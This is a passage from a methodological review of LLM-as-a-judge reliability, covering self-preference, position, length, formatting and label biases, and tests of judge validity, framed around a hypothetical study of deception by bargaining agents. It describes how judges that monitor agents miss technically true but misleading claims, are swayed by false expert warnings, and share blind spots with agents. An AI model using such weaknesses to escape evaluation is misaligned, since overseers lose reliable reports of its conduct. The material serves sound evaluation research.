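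The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before this training, so the training had not made the summaries better. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference.

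Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes preference. Training a model to pick its own text from a pair might also teach it to pick that text when asked which is better. In another test, they swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but on the other the swap made no clear difference.

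A judge might instead favour any text that resembles what it would write, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested eight models as judges of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight models. However, people preferred the other model's answer in only 278 of 2,238 cases, and in many of these the two answers may have been close in quality.

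Wataoka and colleagues could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so they tested familiarity on six open models. Four of them favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and the effect was about as strong when another model had written the answer. This suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, underrated its own answers overall.

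Awuni and colleagues found further support for familiarity. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in text from their own family as in text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish a cause, since something else could make a text both easier to predict and better.

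*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a 7-point scale. Most gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two included, it was 0.18 points and varied widely between judges.

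Labels had a clearer effect. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whichever model had made it. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence for recognition and against familiarity, since each model had a distinctive pattern of choices. But all the models chose from the same sentences, so the experiment couldn't test familiarity with a model's wording, which is what perplexity largely measures. Recognition and familiarity may both affect scores, depending on whether the judge receives a label or only the text.

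A judge may also prefer its own output because that output is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual questions and programming tasks with verifiable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The more accurate judges preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When only one of the two models had solved a maths problem and the strongest judges chose their own answer, they were correct about 95% to 97% of the time.

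The same judges did badly when their own answer was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. Strong models make fewer errors, so their preferences can be right on average even if they rarely detect the errors they do make. That average accuracy is of little help to researchers using a judge to find unusual failures, such as the few dishonest sellers in a set of mostly honest ones.

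### How much of the measured bias was real

An 86% preference for wrong answers may not be favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right answer when another model gives it, and may prefer a wrong answer from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the judge's support for the two wrong answers as self-preference.

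They repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those by Chen et al. and Panickssery et al. On average, the difficulty of judging such questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. About half the results were no longer statistically significant.

In the repeated experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average of 54% of its vote to its own wrong maths answers and about 34% to other models' wrong answers to the same problems, a self-preference of 20 percentage points. That estimate rests on only 20 problems, but the larger Qwen and Llama models also kept a clear bias on factual questions, of up to 23 points. So Chen and colleagues were right that strong judges favour their own errors, but the original figures greatly overstated the size of the bias.

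With summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 supported its own inferior ones 18 to 23 points less than equally inferior ones by other models. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and it may have made errors. Still, the experiment most often cited for self-preference is no longer good evidence of it, although models may well recognise their own writing.

The effect has not disappeared in newer models. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Each model also played a doctor in conversations with a simulated patient, one for each of 200 cases, and the judges ranked the eight conversations for each case. Here the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly grow with the length of the conversation. Some of this bias may reflect genuine differences in the models' medical judgements.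 A model that has learned to favour one treatment will recommend it and then give a high rank to answers that recommend it.

Other results vary by judge and task. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four judges to score simulated complaint-handling conversations, which are closer to a negotiation than medical questions are. Every judge favoured its own family most, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the others. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and outside judges and found no significant family preference in any of the three families tested. A researcher therefore can't correct the scores in one study by subtracting the self-preference measured in another.

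### Clear differences and close ones

*GAUGE*, which found that satisfaction ratings are a weak indicator of success, also tested how much self-preference affects a ranking. It covers 25 agents built from 14 models by six developers. The agents handled retail and airline requests from simulated customers, and largely automatic checks determined whether they had completed each task. Four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, then scored the conversations from 1 to 7.

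Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents. None of the agents ran on Opus 4.8, so this was a preference for other models in the judge's family. With an older pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.67 points wider for Claude agents.

*GAUGE* attributes this difference to self-preference in the Claude judges. But a comparison of two judges can't show which one is biased. The two agents that did best on the task checks both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The Claude judge ranked them fourth and sixth, and the GPT judge ranked them eighth and ninth. Both judges ranked the three OpenAI agents highest, although these came third, seventh and ninth on the checks. The success rates were too close to be sure of the true order, but some of the 0.75 points may come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude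 agents.

Despite this bias, Opus 4.8 ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the task checks did (rank correlation 0.94), and the correlations for the other three judges were between 0.84 and 0.94. The agents' average scores ranged from about 1.9 to 5.6, so a shift of 0.75 points could not move a very poor agent to the top.

The 11 most successful agents, however, all scored between about 4.7 and 5.6, so a bias of 0.75 points is almost as large as the range of their scores. None of the four judges could rank these agents reliably. Their correlations were between 0.25 and 0.51, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Opus 4.8 gave the less successful one the higher score 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs with larger differences.

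Self-preference is only one possible reason for these mistakes. GPT-5.5 made more of them than Opus 4.8. *GAUGE* attributes the mistakes mainly to the agents being nearly equal, since the task checks are also too imprecise to tell the agents apart with confidence.

### One model in every role

In the bargaining study, all the agents run on one model. Suppose the judge runs on that model too and adds 0.4 points to every honesty score. If the scores should be 6.0 without the private channel and 5.5 with it, the judge will give 6.4 and 5.9. Both are too high, but the difference is still 0.5. The researchers could report the channel's effect, but they couldn't claim that the agents scored 6.4 for honesty or passed a threshold of 6.

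This works only if the bias is constant, and Ansari and colleagues found that it changed with length. A model's self-preference was smaller when its answer to a medical question was longer than usual, but larger when its side of a patient conversation was longer than usual. A private channel could easily make negotiations longer, so it could change the judge's bias as well as the agents' behaviour. The bias can also shrink when scores are near the top of the scale, because the judge has less room to raise them.

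Errors that the judge shares with the agents are a more serious problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. As a result, judges tended to overestimate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

In a negotiation, the shared error might concern what counts as deception. Suppose the channel leads sellers to replace outright lies with technically true but misleading claims, which the study's definition counts as deceptive but the model doesn't. The judge will then miss more deception in the half with the channel, so subtracting one half's result from the other's won't remove the error, and the channel may appear to make sellers more honest.

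### Different models at the same table

If the agents run on different models, self-preference biases any comparison between them. Two equally honest sellers would receive different scores if only one of them ran on the judge's model. When a deal fails, the judge might also be more inclined to blame the agent from another developer. Self-preference also biases the comparison between the halves of the study with and without the channel if the judge's model plays more often in one of them. Researchers can prevent this by using the same mix of models, in the same roles, in both halves.

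The effect can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four judges with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two models. The unbalanced panels gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons.

The model that plays an agent's partner also affects how the agent behaves, and changing the judge afterwards can't remove that effect. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 both to play a user and to judge the agents that helped that user. The old transcripts would still have contained Claude's behaviour as the user even if a new judge had scored them, so the researchers reran every conversation with another model in both roles.

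Claude remained the most successful agent in all three versions. With GPT-5.4 as user and judge, the GPT agent's success rate fell by 13.1 percentage points, while the other two agents' rates fell by 25.0 on average. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, the Gemini agent's rate fell by 7.9 points and the others' by 5.2. The GPT result looks like self-preference and the Gemini result like the opposite, but either could come from how well the agent and user worked together. To separate these causes in a bargaining study, researchers would have to vary the partner and the judge independently.

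### Choosing the judge

The most useful precaution is to use a judge from a developer that supplied none of the agents. A different model from the same developer is not enough. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Awuni and colleagues never had a judge score its own text, and still found that judges in every family preferred text from their own family. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked another model from its family second of nine, while both other judges ranked that model fourth.

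Changing the judge can also show whether the main result depends on which model does the judging. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of agents that protect a client's private information, replaced a DeepSeek judge with Claude Haiku 4.5. Individual scores changed, but the three tested models stayed in the same order. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so this is modest evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the judge. An outside judge must also be good at the task. Replacing a judge that shares the agents' blind spots with one that can't follow the negotiation would do little to improve the bargaining study.

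When the agents come from every major developer, no judge is fully independent. Researchers can instead have each agent scored only by judges from other developers, as long as they adjust for how strict each judge is. Otherwise, an agent could score lower than another just because its judges were stricter.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces a bias that only one of them has. If one of three judges favours its own model family by 0.75 points and the others have no preference, the average still favours that family by 0.25. But averaging does little to reduce errors that the judges share. In *GAUGE*, the average of all four judges chose the wrong agent in 27 of 87 close pairs, exactly as many as the best single judge. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

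Even judges from different developers may share a bias that people don't. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A study that used a panel of judges to check its agents' self-reports could therefore find agreement even if both measures were wrong.

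Hiding the agents' identities is easy and worth doing, especially given the effect of the "your own" label, but it leaves most of the bias in place. Ansari and colleagues measured a preference of 1.22 places in judges that didn't know who had written the answers. When they added the model names for 200 questions, the bias fell by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, so a better rubric may not solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reasoning before the verdict substantially reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results from reasoning once they added their control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

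A same-model judge can still be useful as a check. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which describes a system of agents that maintains technical documentation, took its main results from a panel of three judges outside the agents' model family and separately ran a fourth judge from within it. The fourth judge preferred the agents' work less often than the panel did on one measure and more often on another, so the direction of the bias was not predictable.

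The bargaining researchers could do the same, using an outside judge for the main result and the agents' own model as a second judge. They can't calculate self-preference, because all their agents run on one model and they have no other model's output to compare. But they can check whether the measured effect of the private channel is the same with both judges. If it isn't, people should read the transcripts on which the judges disagree, and some on which they agree, since both judges may have missed the same lies.

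## How order, length and other agents' messages change a verdict

A judge from an independent developer may still change its verdict if researchers rearrange, lengthen or relabel the text it reads. These effects occur regardless of who wrote the text, so switching to a different judge doesn't reliably remove them.

### Order and repetition

When a judge compares two texts of similar quality, their order can decide the result. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models each judged pairs of similarly long summaries of science articles, seeing every pair twice, in opposite orders. On 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt, the judge chose the same position both times, and so picked a different summary each time. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first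 when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after.

Some judges strongly prefer one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even more capable models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons, in which one model had written all the answers.

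Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in current models. Five judges that could declare a tie showed almost no preference for the first of two identical answers. But a tie is easy to choose when the answers are identical, and no two negotiations will be identical. Close comparisons cause most of the inconsistency in verdicts, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that they often matter least for recovering a ranking. This is less reassuring for the bargaining study, where one model plays every agent, than for a leaderboard of very different models.

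Swapping the order once can't separate a preference for a position from plain inconsistency, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of trials that disagree with the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (trials giving the most common verdict / all trials)

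If 40 of 50 trials favour the same answer, the flip rate is 20%. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and 28% of questions had a rate above 20%. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and setting it to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers, so some of these flips may be order effects. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found some inconsistency even with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each and gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them, though the overall winner never changed.

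Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, but this is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in every pair, so self-preference could explain part of the result, as Yagubyan acknowledges. The paper also does not make clear whether "first" means the position in the prompt or the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. If it means the position, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would appear to flip about half the time, because the order was random, yet more than a quarter of questions had no flips.

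Repeating the judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. A single trial matched the judge's 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 trials on average, and on the less stable questions it took 15 to reach even 90%. However, the majority is only the judge's usual verdict and may be wrong. The two judges' majorities agreed on just 22 of the 29 questions, and rewording the prompt changed the majority in five of 20 cases. Both judges are small, older models and the pairs were deliberately close, so these figures won't carry over directly to labelling negotiations. The bargaining researchers could estimate their own flip rate by having the judge label 40 transcripts five times each.

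Researchers who ask a judge model which of two sellers was more honest should repeat the comparison in both orders. Suppose one seller wins eight of ten trials when its transcript comes first and three of ten when it comes second. It wins 55% of trials overall, so the verdicts barely favor either seller. But the transcript in first place wins 15 of the 20 trials, which suggests a strong bias toward that position. The remedy that requires the fewest judgments is to judge each pair once in each order and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did.

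On its own, letting the judge answer "equal" increased inconsistency in six of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, often because a judge answered "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. Consistency improved when the judge also analysed the summaries on each criterion before choosing, but most of its consistent verdicts were then ties. It called more than half of the comparisons equal in both orders and picked the same winner in only 9% to 29%.

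Order also matters when a judge scores one item at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed rubric order with a balanced mix of orders. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric at random for each transcript takes little effort and spreads this effect across both halves of the bargaining study. The judge should also score each transcript in a new conversation, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) warns that scores left in the prompt can influence later ones.

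### Length and format

A longer text can look more thorough even when it adds nothing of value. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then counted each summary's words with a program and had the model rewrite any that missed the target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

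Judges differ in whether they prefer longer answers. Soumik had five models compare answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the longer versions, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. All five preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they weren't judging by length alone.

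Researchers can test whether length affects a judge by adding material that shouldn't change the verdict. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads an agent's record with extra steps and checks whether the judge then prefers it. The bargaining researchers could add polite but empty messages to some transcripts and have the judge label both versions. This would be better than rewriting each negotiation to a fixed length, which would destroy the evidence. Setting the same limit on the total number of messages in both halves of the study would also reduce the difference in length, though it could change how the agents negotiate.

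Adjusting statistically for length could remove part of a real effect. If a private channel leads sellers to tell more elaborate lies, for example, the extra length is a result of the deception.

Formatting can matter more than position or length. Soumik gave five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, so readability doesn't seem to explain the whole preference.

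To avoid this, researchers can convert every transcript to the same plain layout before judging. In the bargaining study, the label "private" needs a separate check because it may suggest secrecy. The researchers could give the judge the same honest message twice, labelled once as "private" and once as "channel B". If the question is only whether a claim about a price limit is false, the judge doesn't need the channel label.

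### Names and roles

A judge that sees a name or title may trust an expert's claim without checking it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those labelled as coming from a human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so reading those explanations is a poor way to look for this bias.

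Naming the type of source behind a statement can have only a small effect on its rating. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared ratings of the same statements with and without such a label. It reported average shifts of under 1% for four models, and their direction varied. By contrast, all ten judges in the study by Chae and colleagues reacted to the "your own" label in the same direction.

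A judge can be misled even when it can inspect the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database transfer, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the work 0.70 and failed it. In a negotiation, one agent might supply such a warning by accusing the other of lying.

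To test for this bias, researchers can swap the labels while keeping the messages the same. To correct it, they can replace names and titles with neutral ones such as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2", assigned at random. The judge may still need to know which agent is the seller, because a claim to have a minimum price makes sense only from a seller. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes hiding identities from the debating agents. That would change the interaction as well as the measurement, so the bargaining researchers should hide names only in the judge's copy unless they want to study anonymous bargaining.

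### The same answer with and without other agents' messages

Researchers can remove formatting and titles, but the other agents' messages may be what they want to study. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested how these messages affect both an agent's answer and a judge's rating of it. They used 500 questions from each of the benchmarks TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro (a broad range of academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions).

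The agents were four small open models. Each agent first answered a question alone, such as what happens if you swallow gum, then answered again after seeing messages from six invented people. The messages were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. As a control, the agent answered a second time without seeing any messages.

On TruthfulQA, messages changed how strongly the answers supported the wrong claim, as estimated by a classifier. The average was 14.2% without messages, 9.0% after correct ones and 32.6% after wrong ones. With wrong messages, the figure rose from 25.5% to 39.7% when one of the six people had a title such as "team leader".

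Guerra and colleagues tested whether the messages also affected the judges. Each judge rated the same final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once with the messages visible and once without, so a systematic difference between the two ratings had to come from the judge's reaction to the messages. The four agent models all acted as judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

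A statistical model summarised the judge's reaction to the visible messages in a number called γ (gamma), while accounting for the quality of each answer and the strictness of each judge. A positive γ means that the judge rates the same answer higher when the messages are all correct and lower when they are all wrong. A negative γ means the reverse.

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
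|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | Not tested | Not tested |

These values describe changes in the odds of a high rating, not points on the 5-point scale. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being rated at least 4 when the judge can't see the messages. If the judge is Mistral and all the visible messages are correct, the chance rises to about 65%. If the judge is GPT-5.4-mini and all the visible messages are wrong, it rises to about 54%.

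The choice of judge can therefore change how much the messages appear to affect the agents. Wrong messages made the agents' answers worse. Mistral would exaggerate this damage because it also rated answers lower when shown wrong messages, while Gemma would understate it because it rated them higher. These shifts kept the same direction when the researchers excluded each judge's ratings of answers from its own model family, so self-preference doesn't explain them. Mistral may partly rate the whole discussion, and other judges may rate an answer higher because it looks better beside false claims, but the experiment wasn't designed to test these explanations.

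The statistical model also assumes that correct and wrong messages shift ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions. This matters for the bargaining study because, if seeing any discussion at all made a judge harsher, γ could fail to capture that effect.

The judges' trouble recognising correct answers may also have contributed. They rated answers known to be correct 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when the prompt included the correct answer. Guerra and colleagues didn't test whether including it also makes judges less sensitive to the messages, which matters here because the bargaining judge receives both agents' true price limits. The study's messages were also short and scripted, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real negotiation.

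### When the treatment changes what the judge reads

In the bargaining study, the private channel is the treatment, and it adds messages to the transcript. The measured difference in deception between the two halves then combines two effects:

measured effect = change in the agents' behaviour + change in how the judge reads the same behaviour

Adding a private channel can raise the measured deception rate even if agents don't lie more and the judge treats private messages like any others. Suppose the judge mistakes one honest message in 100 for a lie, independently of the others, and one such mistake is enough to label an episode "deceptive". An honest episode with ten messages then has a 9.6% chance of getting that label. If the channel adds ten more honest messages, the chance rises to 18.2%.

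Hiding the private messages from the judge wouldn't solve the problem, because sellers in the bargaining study may lie in those messages and the judge would miss it. Guerra and colleagues could hide the discussion because they rated only the final answer. If the judge finds more deception when it can read the private messages, the increase could come from bias or from lies it can now see.

Two small tests could help separate these explanations. In the first, researchers add harmless private messages, such as "Thanks, let me think about it", to transcripts that lack the private channel and that people have labelled honest. If the researchers also repeat the original judgments to allow for random variation, any increase in "deceptive" labels is the judge's error. In the second, they take episodes with the channel and ask the judge only whether the public claims are false, once with the private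 messages visible and once without. The agents' instructions are enough to answer that question, so the private messages should rarely change the answer.

### How much of an episode to show

The right amount of material depends on the question the judge must answer.

| What the judge sees | Question it can answer | What it may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every message and both agents' instructions | Did either agent make a false claim about its limit, costs or alternatives? | It may react to irrelevant messages, or blame an agent for not knowing something only the other side knew |
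| Only what one agent could see at the time | Did the agent act honestly and sensibly, given what it knew? | It may miss lies that this agent couldn't have detected |
| Only the final offer or message | Is this offer or statement acceptable in itself? | It can't detect earlier misconduct that left the ending unchanged |

Suppose a seller acting for a company gets a false cost figure from a colleague and repeats it to the buyer. A judge that sees everything can tell that the figure is false, while one that sees only the seller's information can tell that the seller had no reason to doubt it. Under the study's definition of deception, which compares an agent's claims with its own instructions, this is an honest mistake. Judging the seller's later conduct fairly may also require hiding what happened afterwards. *Counsel* (2026) gives the judge only the information the agent had at each step.

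*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the final message alone can mislead. The study used 100 correct records from a simulated customer-support desk and 300 copies with one planted fault each. In 200 of these copies, the fault did not change the reply to the customer. For example, the agent might issue a refund of the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these unchanged replies, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct records equally often because the text it read was the same in both, so its flags did not distinguish faulty records from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct records.

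Showing the judge more didn't make it check everything. In 50 other records, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The step-checking judge caught only nine, eight of which had the same wording. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it also missed some of the faults it had caught before. These results come from a small model in one simulated setting, but they suggest asking the judge separately about each kind of claim or action that matters.

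The final state can be enough when researchers only want to know whether an agent completed a task. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 records of agents operating phones. Four judges were 80.5% to 85.5% accurate when they saw only the last screenshot. Seeing up to 48 screenshots from the whole run raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. The full record helped much less here than it did with Mohammadi's hidden faults.

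The full view also makes the input longer, which some models handle much better than others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges compared two responses to material of different lengths. GPT-5.6 stayed about 81% accurate from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small model built for quick decisions was 78% accurate at 4,000 tokens but lost about 20 percentage points at 8,000. The group with the longest material was too small for firm conclusions, but a current frontier model could probably read a complete negotiation without losing much accuracy.

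That test doesn't show whether the model would connect two messages far apart in a conversation. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customers' transactions, separates faults within one turn from faults that span several. The bargaining researchers could do the same with planted lies. One seller might claim a minimum of $48 when its instructions give $40, a lie the judge can check from a single message. Another might tell the buyer it has no other offers and then, 15 messages later, invent a rival bidder. If the judge catches the first lie but misses the second, the researchers could have it read each message alongside the relevant instructions and the speaker's earlier claims.

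## Testing whether a judge measures what it is said to measure

Planting lies in transcripts is a demanding test of a judge. Researchers more often start with an easier test, checking whether the judge gives the same verdict twice on the same transcript. Passing this test doesn't show that the judge can detect deception, since a judge that labelled every transcript "deceptive" would also pass.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found less extreme examples among 21 judges that compared chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with an agreement of 0.992 between its own runs, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192, where 0 means the answer shown first wins half the time and 0.5 means it always or never wins. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for position bias. Both judges were consistent partly because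 each kept favoring answers in one position.

The bargaining researchers could use five kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the researchers do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Have the judge label the same transcripts several times | Random variation | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Agreement between judges | Have a model from another developer label them too | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes the models share |
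| Agreement with people | Compare the judge with several people, and those people with one another | A judge that reads the rubric differently from people | Reliance on something that merely accompanies deception, such as long messages |
| Controlled edits | Change a transcript in ways that should or shouldn't change its label | A judge that ignores the facts that make a claim false | Mistakes on lies that the edits don't cover |
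| Logged outcomes | Check whether the labels predict something in the log that deception should affect | Labels unrelated to what the agents did | Mistakes that don't weaken the expected link |

### Repeat runs

*M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests agents in games where their interests partly conflict, runs its judge five times on each record and takes the median score or the most common label. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tried the same approach with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on difficult pairs of answers. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, the majority of three 47.5%, and the majority of five 48.2%. Adding votes hardly helped because their errors were almost perfectly correlated.

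As a shortcut, some researchers calculate reliability from a single run, using statistics from classical test theory, the traditional theory of exam scores. One of these statistics, KR-20, applies to checklists of yes-or-no items and is high when texts that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that KR-20, a reliability coefficient, can provide very little information about the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and so knew the correct verdict on every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of their items wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked barely more reliable.

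A standard form of the coefficient shows why:

KR-20 ≈ K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

K is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With ten items and a correlation of 0.098, this gives 0.98 / 1.882, or 0.52. The correlation came from how Zhu built the answers, and the judge's errors barely changed it. The close match was partly luck, since the same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But in simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

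Two other statistics that resemble the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision also underrated a perfect judge. The dependability index gave it 0.54 to 0.68, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy 0.75 to 0.85. Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, describing how much the texts vary, and reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so researchers could start by rewriting those lines.

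The bargaining researchers could easily misread KR-20 if they used a deception checklist. If the private channel made some episodes much more deceptive than others, KR-20 could rise in the half of the study with that channel, even if the judge were no more accurate there.

### Agreement between judges

A second judge is most useful when it disagrees with the first. By comparing three judges, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found invented scores for qualities that didn't apply to a trial, and they excluded those scores from their averages.

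Agreement is weaker evidence because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges label 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

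Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.6.

Agreement between judges can still support a limited claim. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) used three judges from different developers, which agreed with kappas of 0.58 and 0.47 on two tasks. The paper reasonably concludes that no single judge dominates the scores. To show that the scores were also meaningful, it compared them with human ratings.

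Judges may agree more about rankings than about the scores themselves, as with the honesty scores of Miceli-Barone and colleagues. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges scored 2,070 agent runs. After averaging by model and settings, their scores correlated at 0.95 or higher on all three measures, but the choice of judge still shifted the scores. Judges could also agree on a wrong ranking if they share a flawed prompt, as in Beesetty's study of failure labels.

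### Agreement with people

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges from nine developers. They used the human preferences from MT-Bench, along with JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench, where each pair has a preferred and a rejected answer.

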